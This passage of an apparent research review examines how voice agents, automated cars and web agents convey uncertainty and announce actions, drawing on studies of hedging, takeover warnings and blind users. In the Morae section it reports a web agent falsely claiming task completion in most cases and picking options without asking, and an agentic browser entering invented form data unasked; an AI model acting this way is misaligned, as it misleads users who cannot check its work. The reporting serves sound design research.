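| Source of doubt | What the agent could say | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it heard correctly | "I heard Friday. Is that right?" | The user, in a word |
| What the user wants | "You'd be staying another night. Do you need a hotel?" | The user, perhaps after some thought |
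| Whether the action will work | "The airline hasn't confirmed the Friday seat yet, so I've kept Thursday." | The agent, by checking again |

A single percentage hides these differences. Suppose the agent is 98% sure that it heard the day correctly, 85% sure that the user needs a hotel and 95% sure that the booking will go through. If the three are independent, the agent is about 79% sure of the whole plan. A user who hears "I'm 79% sure" can't tell that most of the doubt is about whether they need a hotel, a question they could settle immediately. The confidence scores in older telephone systems covered only what the system had heard.

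An agent may still be unsure whether an action worked after taking it. Xu and colleagues distinguish between choosing a tool, running it and checking that it had the intended effect. For example, an airline's system might accept a request and then reject the payment. Until the agent has looked up the new booking, "I've sent the request and I'm checking it" is more accurate than "You're booked".

### Words and percentages

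People disagree about what words such as "likely" mean. In a 2014 study, David Budescu and his colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret statements from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%, but readers took both to mean something closer to 50%. Their estimates came closer to the intended ones when the numerical range appeared next to the words. An agent that says "very likely" may therefore leave its user too doubtful.

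Small changes in wording can also affect how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began with "I am certain it's", 88% for "I'm sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "fairly" and "pretty" may be chance, but the drop at "not sure" is far too large to be. Someone who hears "I'm not sure" may disregard the answer even if it is right 70% of the time.

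Numbers are more precise than words, but research cited in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) shows that even experts often misinterpret numerical probabilities, and that many people prefer words. *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) cites work on written forecasts in which hedge words led to more cautious decisions than numbers did.

A spoken percentage is also one more figure for the listener to remember. Like a price, it needs a label, as in "There's an 80% chance that the airline will waive the fee."

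### An experiment with "I'm not sure, but..."

In 2023, Kim and colleagues tested how people react when an AI system expresses doubt. Their 404 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use the internet. Most also saw answers that the team had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Four of these eight answers were wrong.

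One group saw the answers without hedges. For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". A third group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems" on half of the answers. The last group saw no AI answers.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
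| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 33% | 48% | 40% | 65% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was right | 89% | 90% | 89% | 78% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the system and improved their accuracy. The effects of impersonal hedges were smaller and not statistically significant. But even with first-person hedges, people got more than half of the questions wrong when the AI was wrong, and they did no better overall than people without AI.

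The two kinds of wording also led people to explain the doubt differently. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed it to the system's own limits, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. People in the impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. An agent could use this difference by saying "I'm not sure you need a hotel" when it is guessing and "It's not clear whether the hotel has a room" when the problem is at the hotel. However, first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, and one participant called it "very non-committal".

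The hedges in this experiment contained no information about which answers were wrong, because the team placed them at random. They probably helped because the AI was wrong half the time, so extra suspicion was often justified. If an agent is right 95% of the time, random hedges will mostly cast doubt on correct actions. The participants also took about two minutes per question and could look things up, while someone listening to an agent in a car may have only a few seconds and no way to check.

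### Hedging in the right place

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied what happens when hedges do carry information. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks one from a set of 24 and places it. The person can't see the model's pieces or board, much as someone on the phone can't see the booking page.

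The team showed these written exchanges to 210 people, who decided whether to accept each move or do something else, such as asking the model to explain. The model had picked the right piece only 36% of the time in these exchanges.

| What people received | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
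| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The description, with hedges when the model's own estimates were uncertain | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The model often repeated the person's own vague description, which gave them nothing to check. A precise description added only about five words, or two seconds of speech, and people accepted far fewer wrong moves without rejecting more correct ones. Similarly, "the 9:10 on Friday, with one stop" gives a user more to check than "your Friday flight", even if the agent doesn't say how sure it is.

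Hedges on wrong moves helped further, but the researchers could place them accurately only because they knew the right answers. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, 13 of the 42 hedged moves were correct, and acceptance of those moves fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the lack of a hedge as a sign of confidence. The study was too small to establish either change.

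The team also tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and found that all three models became less certain when instructions were vague. But when several pieces looked alike, the models tended to pick one with almost as much confidence as when none did, even though look-alikes raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. If a user asks for "the nine o'clock flight" and there is one in the morning and one in the evening, an agent with this weakness might book the wrong one without mentioning the other.

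The models seldom asked for help either. GPT-4.1 asked a clarifying question after 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 after 6.2% and GPT-5 after 16.7%.

### Forecasts read by a synthetic voice

Stokes and colleagues tested spoken hedges with a task about icy roads. On each of 12 evenings, participants received a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of a fictional budget, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $3,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three.

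In their second experiment, 128 people heard one of five versions of the forecast. The plainest gave the most likely temperature in a normal synthetic voice. Other versions added hedges such as "might be around", paused before numbers, or said the important words more slowly and at a slightly lower pitch. The vaguest version also had the rising intonation of a question, the voice change that people in a pilot study had noticed most.

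None of this had a measurable effect on listeners' decisions, their confidence or their trust in the forecast, possibly because every version gave a range of temperatures with a "50% chance", so listeners could rely on the figures and ignore the voice. Since no version left out the percentage, the experiment also can't show what a spoken percentage adds.

In a follow-up with 218 people, *Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) compared written forecasts with the same words read by one of six synthetic voices. Both came with a chart that had no temperature scale. Listeners made fewer rational decisions than readers but were slightly more confident in their decisions (85.5% compared with 82.4%). Which voice they heard did not significantly affect their decisions.

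The spoken forecasts lasted about 30 seconds, and in 69% of cases people played them only once. The researchers suggest that listeners may have struggled to remember the figures. The effect on decisions is uncertain, since only one of the two earlier experiments found riskier choices with speech. People may also react differently to an agent that reports doubt about its own judgement than to a forecast about uncertain weather.

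### What pauses and intonation convey

People can hear doubt in a human voice. Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, recorded people answering general-knowledge questions and asked listeners to judge how likely the speakers were to know the answers. Listeners were less confident in an answer if it came after a longer delay or had rising intonation. When a speaker said they didn't know, a longer delay made listeners think the speaker was more likely to recognize the right answer.

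The researchers then edited the recordings so the delay lasted either one or five seconds, and found the same pattern. Filling the pause with "um" or "uh" made an answer sound even less certain than silence did.

An agent's pauses can mislead users about how sure it is, because they often have nothing to do with doubt. An agent that waits five seconds for an airline's server and then says "There's a seat at 9:10" may sound unsure of something it has just looked up. If it says "There are no seats" after the same delay, the user may suspect that the agent could find one if it tried harder. A short "I'm checking with the airline" gives the user another explanation for the delay.

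Synthetic voices can also sound unsure. The survey *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) cites a 2022 study in which synthetic speech sounded more confident without fillers and least confident with one in the middle of a sentence. But an agent that tries to sound unsure may also sound dishonest. *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* (Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues, 2021) found that people judge certainty and honesty from a common pattern in the voice.

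Even in people, tone is an imperfect guide to how certain the speaker is. Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011), in *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, asked speakers how certain they were and listeners how certain the speakers sounded, and the answers often differed. A synthetic voice's tone may have no connection to how likely the words are to be right. In many voice agents, a language model writes the reply and separate software reads it out. The software gets the words but not the probability that they are right, so it reads a guess as smoothly as a fact. Models that produce speech directly can learn from recordings of people to hesitate, but they won't necessarily hesitate when they are likely to be wrong.

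Listeners who are used to hearing doubt in human speech may mistake an agent's smooth delivery for knowledge. To counter this, developers can try a prompt like the one in *MetaFaith* (2025), which tells a model to use fillers such as "uh" and "I guess" only if they match its confidence. Stating the doubt in words is probably safer, because the agent can then also specify what it is unsure about. The voice should still suit the words, since listeners expect the two to match, according to *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025). Listeners may miss the doubt in "I'm not sure this is refundable" if the agent says it in a cheerful sales voice.

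### Whether models know when they are right

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of its answers with 80% stated confidence are correct. Calibration alone doesn't make the confidence useful. A model that is right 53% of the time and has a stated confidence of 53% for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers to doubt.

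When Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 how sure it was of its choices in the puzzle game, its average confidence was 55% and its accuracy 53%. But for a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong choice, the model would have given the correct one higher confidence only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the moves in the study with 210 people, its confidence was no better than guessing at distinguishing correct choices from wrong ones, which helps explain why its hedges were of so little use.

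ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. Some questions had answers that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The team scored each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is 90% sure scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly says "25%" averages 0.1875.

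Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, the best of the 15 models. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. It nearly always stated a confidence of either about 25% or at least 80%, and it was often wrong when confident.

Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 scored worse when set to reason less. This matters for voice agents because developers may choose a small model or limit reasoning to avoid long pauses. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

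Newer models don't always do better. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models judged the age of an answer's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the judgement was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly between models, so a user would have learned more from it about which model they were using than about whether the judgement was right. These results come from only one, unusual task.

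Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a clearer signal on much harder problems. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, stated its odds for each, and then attempted 87 of them. When a problem it settled was paired with one it didn't, it had given the settled problem better odds about 71% of the time.

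A model's internal activity may indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that the models' stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. The researchers reduced the mismatch by reading the signal and adjusting the model's activity so that its stated confidence followed the signal. This requires access to the model's internals, which developers usually don't have with commercial models.

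None of these tests involved bookings or payments. Before an agent tells users that it is "80% sure" of a hotel booking, its developer should check whether users kept about 80% of the past bookings the agent was that sure of.

### How often to hedge

Even well-founded hedges lose their value if the user hears them all the time. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and five are wrong. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that if their models hedged whenever their uncertainty was above its median, they would flag 57–68% of wrong moves but also 41–48% of correct ones. The table applies rates in this range to the 100 actions and compares them with two other policies:

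| When the agent hedges | Hedges | Hedges on real errors | Share of hedges that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every action | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| On 60% of wrong actions and 45% of correct ones | About 46 | 3 | 7% |
| On 60% of wrong actions and 5% of correct ones | About 8 | 3 | 39% |

With the middle policy, the user learns almost nothing from a hedge, because about one in 15 hedged actions is wrong, compared with 5% of all actions. In Bliss's experiments, people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms proved true. If they treat hedges the same way, they will act on about one in 15. With the last policy, the agent flags the same three errors with far fewer hedges, but it has to be much better at judging when it is wrong.

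A hedge also relies on the user to object in time, so an agent that isn't sure enough to act alone should ask instead. In the flight example, the agent can state the new departure time plainly because it has looked it up, but it should ask about the hotel.

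## Automated cars that announce their manoeuvres

An automated car also acts on behalf of the people inside it, and it may have only a few seconds to tell them what it is about to do. A passenger may wonder why the car is slowing down, and a driver may need to take the wheel. Researchers have used simulators and videos to study what the car should say, how much it should say and how early.

### What the car is doing, and why

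Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 university students drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The students controlled the car themselves, but it braked automatically if something such as debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared ahead. About a second before it braked, three of the four groups heard a message:

| Group | Message |
|---|---|
| Action only | "Car is braking" |
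| Reason only | "Obstacle ahead" |
| Action and reason | "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" |
| Neither | None |

Students who heard only "Car is braking" strayed over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both "Car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead". Among students who were not told that the car was braking, hearing the reason made no difference to their driving. Students who heard both parts drove most safely but felt worst, while those who heard only "Obstacle ahead" felt best. Students rated the car higher on qualities such as helpfulness and reliability when it gave a reason.

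Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering, which was still their job. They think the combined message gave drivers too much to process at once. Its length may have added to the problem, because seven words take 2.8 seconds at 150 words a minute, and the car would have started braking before the voice reached "obstacle".

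The evidence on driving is limited. Each group had only 16 students, and of six measures, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, only straying off the road differed significantly. If the messages had no effect and the six measures were independent, at least one would still differ significantly at the 1% level about 6% of the time. Even so, a developer who chose a message by asking people which they liked would have rejected the one associated with the safest driving.

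An agent could also announce an action together with the reason for it. "I'm adding a hotel night" leaves the user to work out why. "I'm adding a hotel night because you have nowhere to stay on Thursday" takes longer to say, but a user who is staying with a friend can immediately hear which assumption is wrong.

### How much to tell passengers

Koo's students had to keep driving while they listened. Passengers in a fully automated car can take in more, and those who can't see the road may depend on the car's voice to follow the journey. Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, showed 35 people, 12 of them with visual impairments, three videos of the same ride in a simulated car without a steering wheel. Each video lasted about six minutes, and each level of information included everything from the level below:

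| Level | What it added | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Safety | A sound when the car sets off or stops |
| Medium | The car's actions and the progress of the journey | "We are now entering the A360 highway." |
| High | Sights and the surroundings at the destination | A statue on the left, or a truck parked in front |

Average trust rose from 3.1 out of 5 at the low level of information to 4.0 at the medium level, but was no higher at the high level (3.9). The amount of information also affected how safe people felt, but the effect was too weak to show which levels differed. Colley and colleagues report that it had no effect on mental workload. Overall, sighted people reported more workload (10.3 on a 20-point scale) than people with visual impairments (7.1).

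People with visual impairments gained most from the step up to the medium level. They rated the system less practical at the high level than at the medium level, while sighted people's ratings hardly changed. Colley and colleagues conclude that the medium level gave people about as much information as they could use.

The type of information may matter as much as the amount. The high level added information about sights and surroundings, the kinds both groups rated least useful. If it had added something people valued more, trust might have kept rising. One blind participant wanted to know the car's speed and the share of the distance covered, while another with a visual impairment wanted to switch off the sightseeing information. A medium level that users can adjust would probably suit more people than any fixed level.

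The announcements worried one sighted participant, because if no prompt sounded for a pedestrian, the car might have failed to detect them. An agent that announces only some of its payments could create the same problem, since users may then assume it isn't spending anything when it is silent.

The participants watched the videos at home, faced no real risk and could not control the car. Their ratings therefore measure how the announcements made them feel, not whether they would notice a mistake in time to stop it.

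### Speaking early enough

People can act on an announcement only if they have time to understand it and decide what to do. Otherwise, it only explains what is happening. In the videos, the sound for each manoeuvre played two seconds before it, and one participant with a visual impairment wanted the sounds earlier.

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look who's talking now*, compared different timings directly. Their 32 participants each took four rides in a simulated car that did all the driving and made unexpected but reasonable moves:

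| Ride | Example |
|---|---|
| Explanation seven seconds before the action | "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." |
| Explanation within a second after the action | "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." |
| Request for permission | "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" |
| No explanation | None |

Participants gave the car higher trust ratings when it explained its actions beforehand than in the other rides. When they ranked the four rides by trust, they placed the ride where the car asked permission about as high as the one where it explained beforehand, and both above the rides where it explained afterwards or not at all. But participants considered the car less intelligent when it asked permission. Differences in workload and anxiety were not statistically significant. Each ride had a different set of events, which may account for part of the difference in trust.

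Because the car always behaved reasonably, participants had little reason to refuse permission. The experiment shows that early explanations can increase trust, but not that they help people catch a bad decision. An agent that confidently announces a flawed plan might gain trust in the same way.

### Requests to take over

Cars with level 3 automation can drive themselves only in certain conditions. The driver may then read or watch a video, but has to take over when the car signals, for instance because the lane markings have become unclear. Researchers have studied these signals in detail because a driver who responds too late may crash.

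Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on control transitions. They cite an analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to start steering or braking. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Some drivers took much longer than others, so a warning time based on the average would endanger the slower ones.

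Liang and colleagues divide the warning time into the time drivers need to take over and a buffer for completing the manoeuvre safely. The studies they compare recommend warnings of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, drivers take over in 2.65 seconds, which leaves a buffer of six seconds. If a warning comes too early, drivers may see no danger and treat it as a false alarm.

Drivers who take over quickly can still crash. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) reports a small simulator study that combined sounds with scents. Drivers who heard only a sound took over after 3.8 seconds on average, but six of their 12 drives ended in a collision. When a scent came three seconds before the sound, drivers reacted after 2.1 seconds, but three of eight drives still ended in a collision. The numbers are too small to show whether the scent helped.

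In *Driver compliance to take-over requests with different auditory outputs in conditional automation*, Forster, Naujoks and colleagues (2017) tested whether speech helps when drivers have more time. Seventeen drivers read a magazine while a simulated car drove at 130 km/h. Twenty seconds before the lane markings became ambiguous, the car played two beeps and showed a notice in the driver's view of the road. In one of each driver's two drives, a voice also said, "Unclear lane ahead, please take over soon", which took 3.5 seconds in the original German.

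| Average time from the start of the warning | Beeps only | Beeps and speech |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 1.3 s | 1.4 s |
| Hand on the wheel | 7.8 s | 5.7 s |
| Magazine put away and both hands free | 9.1 s | 6.1 s |
| Automation switched off | 9.9 s | 8.3 s |

The beeps alone were enough to make drivers look up. When speech was added, drivers put the magazine away and took hold of the wheel significantly sooner, presumably because they understood sooner what the beeps were for. The difference in when they switched off the automation was not significant. This supports using a sound to get attention and words to give the details, as in the set of sounds for the flight change.

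The benefit came from the drivers who had the beeps-only drive first. Those who started with speech did about as well later with beeps alone, so the words may matter most until people have learned what the beeps mean. Practice may also have helped in the second drive. All but one driver preferred the version with speech, and the other thought speech could become annoying if it was too frequent.

More detailed signals can also make the driver's response smoother. In *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, Chu, Lo and Huang (2026) tested icons and seat vibrations instead of sound on 40 people. When the two were combined, a plain alert led to the fastest reactions but the most abrupt manoeuvres. The smoothest manoeuvres followed signals that showed which side another car was approaching from. Earlier studies they cite have conflicting results on whether people respond faster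 to such information or to an instruction, such as an arrow pointing to the safer lane.

An agent that plans to act unless the user objects also has to allow enough time to object. Saying "The hotel costs a hundred and sixty dollars and is non-refundable" takes more than four seconds. If the agent started a seven-second countdown at the first word, the user would have less than three seconds left to decide and object. Drivers take about that long on average just to start steering or braking, and many people would need longer.

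Unlike a car responding to an obstacle, an agent can usually postpone a payment, so it should use countdowns only for actions the user can easily reverse.

### Listening and talking while driving

A voice lets drivers keep their eyes on the road. Forster and colleagues cite research in which speech-based systems helped people who were driving the car themselves hold a steadier speed and keep their lane better. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), an analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took over more slowly when they were using a handheld device or doing another visual task. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone.

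But conversation takes some attention too. Liang and colleagues give figures from a 2016 study by Körber and others in which drivers responded to an audible takeover request, either while talking on the phone or with nothing else to do. The table shows simple averages of the results for younger and older drivers:

| Traffic | Takeover time with no other task | Takeover time during a phone conversation |
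|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.5 s | 2.7 s |
| Medium | 3.4 s | 3.5 s |
| Heavy | 3.5 s | 3.6 s |

The conversation added about 0.15 seconds on average, during which a car travels five metres at the experiment's speed of 120 km/h. This is small compared with the differences between drivers, and one group was slightly faster while talking. Going from light to medium traffic added about 0.9 seconds. In another study that Liang and colleagues summarize, people took over about 0.2 seconds later when they were on the phone than when they were watching a video. They were slower on the phone with all seven combinations of visual signals, sounds and vibrations, so listening and talking are not necessarily less distracting than looking.

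These experiments measured how quickly people responded to an alarm, so they don't show whether a driver discussing hotel prices would notice a cyclist without an alarm. Drivers may also miss part of what the agent says when they have to give traffic their full attention. Short messages would probably help, as they seem to with pilots preparing to land.

### Official rules and guidance

A U.S. Department of Transportation design guideline measures spoken messages in information units, based on their key nouns and adjectives. The sentence about the hotel has about three units (the hotel, its price and its being non-refundable). One message in the videos by Colley and colleagues has about six. It announces an unforeseen road closure, a construction site, a different route, a one-minute delay and a new arrival time. At 150 words a minute, it would take around 14 seconds to say, which may suit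 a passenger but is far too long for a driver with seven seconds to take over.

The same guideline gives high priority to messages that require a response within five minutes and concern death or injury. Low-priority messages, such as maintenance schedules, need no response for at least five minutes. A hotel payment doesn't fit either description well. It may need an answer within a minute or two if the room is about to sell out, but nobody will be hurt if the driver misses it.

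Campbell, Brown and colleagues (2016) give more detailed advice on message complexity and spoken warnings in *Human Factors Design Guidance for Driver-Vehicle Interfaces*, written for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. They state that their guidance is not a standard, and most of the research behind it concerns safety warnings. The first phase of NHTSA's guidelines on driver distraction covers devices that drivers look at and operate by hand, and is not legally binding either.

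*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets requirements for approving systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. Some of these systems can start a manoeuvre themselves, so they must give drivers enough information to supervise them. The regulation also warns that the better a system is, the less closely drivers are likely to supervise it.

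The car must therefore check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver ignores its warnings, the car must eventually stop. But UNECE acknowledges that this monitoring can't directly detect when a driver's mind is elsewhere. A driver talking to an agent about hotels could keep both hands on the wheel, look straight ahead and pass every check without concentrating on the road.

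### Changing a flight from the driver's seat

Suppose the user says, "Move my Thursday flight to Friday", while driving. The agent can do the work that is easy to undo straight away and leave the rest until the car has parked. The division below is an illustration and has not been tested with drivers:

| Part of the plan | While the car is moving | Once it has parked |
|---|---|---|
| Friday seat | Search, and hold a seat if the airline allows | State the price and buy the seat if the user agrees |
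| Thursday seat | Keep it | State the fee, and cancel only after buying the Friday seat |
| Hotel night | Look up prices | Ask whether the user needs one |
| Meetings and e-mails | Prepare the changes and drafts | Ask before sending anything |

While the user is driving, the agent might say only, "I've held the 9:10 on Friday until six. I'll ask about the rest when you've parked." This takes about seven seconds to say and needs no answer. The driver also learns that the booking is incomplete.

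If the airline doesn't offer a hold, or the hold will expire before the driver arrives, the agent has a reason to interrupt. It could wait for light traffic and say, "The Friday seat may sell out. Do you want to stop somewhere and deal with it?" The driver can answer without remembering any prices, and can go through the payments after they stop driving.

The agent should also stop talking immediately, even mid-sentence, if the car prompts the driver to take over. It should treat any question it was asking as unanswered and later repeat it from the beginning, because an "okay" at that moment could easily be meant for the car.

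## Blind users supervising web agents

Blind people have to supervise an agent by ear or with a braille display even at their own desks, whereas a driver can park and look at a screen before approving a payment. Many blind people have used computers this way for years, so studies of them suggest what practised listeners still miss when an agent does the work.

### How a screen reader presents a page

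A screen reader is a program that speaks the contents of a screen or sends them to a braille display. Widely used ones include NVDA and JAWS for Windows, and Apple's VoiceOver. A screen reader reads a web page in the order of its code, which can differ from the order on the screen. Boise State University's *Reading Order in Web Content* warns that on a badly built page, a user might hear the "Submit" button before the form's instructions.

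Many screen reader users move through a page with keyboard shortcuts that jump to the next heading, link or form field, according to University of Michigan-Flint's *Designing Content for Screen Readers*. The screen reader announces each item they land on, such as "Add to cart, button", so they know where they are. Patapati (2026), in *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough*, notes that a page can change in one place while the user's attention is on another. The user may miss the change unless the web developer has labelled it so that screen readers announce it, and some developers don't do this correctly.

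Practised listeners can take in more speech per minute. Bragg, Reinecke and Ladner (2021), in *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates*, found that people with visual impairments can generally follow faster synthetic speech than sighted people can. Even so, working by ear takes longer. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing the same 60 everyday computer tasks, such as putting a frying pan in an online shopping cart. They also gave the tasks to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025:

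| Average per task | Sighted people | Blind and low-vision people | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99% | 85% | 78% |
| Time | 92 s | 211 s | 325 s |
| Mouse actions | 52 | 0 | 38 |
| Keyboard actions | 21 | 179 | 67 |

Nearly three-quarters of the blind and low-vision participants' keystrokes only moved them around the screen. They often waited for the speech to finish before acting, and repeated an action to make sure it had worked.

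The agent worked more like a sighted person and clicked directly on its target. A sighted user can watch the pointer, but a screen-reader user, even one who can follow fast speech, doesn't hear the items the agent skips and may not hear about the click either.

When the agent worked by keyboard, as blind users do, its success rate fell from 78% to 42% and its average time doubled to almost 11 minutes.

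Commercial products can be just as quiet. Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026), in *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, watched an engineer with very little sight try the voice mode of Perplexity's Comet browser in May 2026. Comet played a sound when it was ready to listen but gave no audible feedback while it worked. During one long delay, he could tell it was still working only because he could make out a coloured animation and knew such systems can be slow. Comet also filled in a form with invented data without asking him, and chose a product option without telling him there was a choice. He still liked how fluid the conversation was. A session with one person can't show how common these faults are, but a larger field study found similar ones.

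### A week with a web agent

In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind or low-vision people a web agent to use for a week. None of them had used one before. The agent was a modified version of TaxyAI, an open-source browser extension that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. It kept a numbered list of its steps that a screen reader could read.

The participants made 638 requests. Some were greetings or compliments, some were questions about what a website could do, and 28 were impossible, such as booking a hotel on the website of the retailer Target. That left 576 feasible tasks. The agent reported that it had completed 484 of them, or 84%, but when the researchers checked the screenshots and logs, they found that most of these reports were wrong:

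| What had happened | Tasks | Share of the 484 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completed the task correctly | 189 | 39% |
| It failed, for example by not sorting products by price | 113 | 23% |
| The request lacked details, and it left fields empty, kept default values or guessed | 107 | 22% |
| Several options fitted the request, and it picked one without asking | 75 | 15% |

In all, 61% of the reports of completion were wrong, and the agent had correctly completed only a third of the feasible tasks.

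One request was to add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to a shopping cart at Target. The agent searched for it, sorted the results by price and chose the first one. It did not mention that three flavours shared the lowest price, or that some of them had better ratings than others. This was arguably not an error, because the agent had done what the user asked. Even if all 75 such cases count as correct, 45% of the agent's reports were still wrong.

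Asking the user to confirm the purchase would probably not have helped. The researchers had instructed the agent to ask before any final step with outside effects, such as buying something or sending a message, but not before adding items to a cart. At the checkout, a user who hears "Shall I buy the sparkling water?" and doesn't know about the other flavours has no reason to say no.

In follow-up interviews, Peng and colleagues found that when a task involved an open choice, participants had not known about it 95% of the time. The researchers chose only three such tasks per person for the interviews, so the exact percentage means little. One participant said she would never have found out without the interview. Participants also had trouble telling when the agent had finished and whether it had succeeded.

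Participants still wanted to keep using the agent alongside their screen readers. With the agent, they completed 40% of tasks and took 42 seconds per task, compared with 25% and 217 seconds with a screen reader alone.

### How Morae decides when to pause

Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that pauses when the user has a choice to make. It runs on GPT-4o. Before each step, the model receives the user's request, a simplified copy of the page's code, a screenshot and a list of what it has done so far. It then works through these stages:

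1. It carries out any critical action that it has not yet completed. These are actions that apply the user's conditions or reveal the information needed for a choice. With the sparkling water, it has to sort by price before it can tell whether several products are tied.
2. It asks itself what the request leaves open, for instance whether several products share the lowest price or whether a travel date is missing. It checks each question against the page and answers "yes", "no", "unanswerable" or "not important".
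3. If any answer is "yes", it checks whether it has enough information for the user to choose. If it doesn't know the flavours or ratings, it looks them up first.
4. It plays a distinctive tone, describes the options and waits. The user can type an answer or use a short form that Morae creates for the purpose, with a button for each flavour, for example.

If no answer is "yes", Morae continues without interrupting.

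Morae also plays a click when it presses a button, a typing sound when it enters text and another sound when an action succeeds. After a task, the user can have a second model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, check the result on the screen. This check doesn't rely on the model that did the work, though both could misread the same page.

### The test on 256 tasks

The team tested Morae on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which required a pause. They compared it with OpenAI's Operator, a web agent from early 2025, and with simpler uses of GPT-4o, running each task three times with each agent. When a task required a pause, an agent succeeded if it paused at exactly the step the researchers had marked, so the test did not measure whether it then finished the task.

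| Agent | Success when a pause was needed | Success when no pause was needed | Share of pauses that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to pause if a choice was unclear | 18% | 33% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, asking itself questions at every step | 41% | 28% | 33% |
| Operator | 51% | 56% | 59% |
| Morae | 66% | 45% | 60% |

Simply telling GPT-4o to pause worked badly. Having it ask itself questions helped, but without the first stage it often paused before it had gathered what the user needed to know.

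Morae recognized more choices than Operator but completed fewer of the tasks that required no pause. Their overall success rates were 55% and 53%, respectively. About two in five of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came too early, which could lead users to answer without listening.

These results are for 2025 agents, and newer models would probably do better. But they would still have to judge which differences matter to a particular user. For example, someone buying water for guests may not care about the flavour.

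### Ten people compare three agents

Ten people, seven totally blind and three legally blind, then tried nine tasks with each of three agents. The tasks involved shopping at Target, changing events in Google Calendar and editing in Google Docs.

| Average | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
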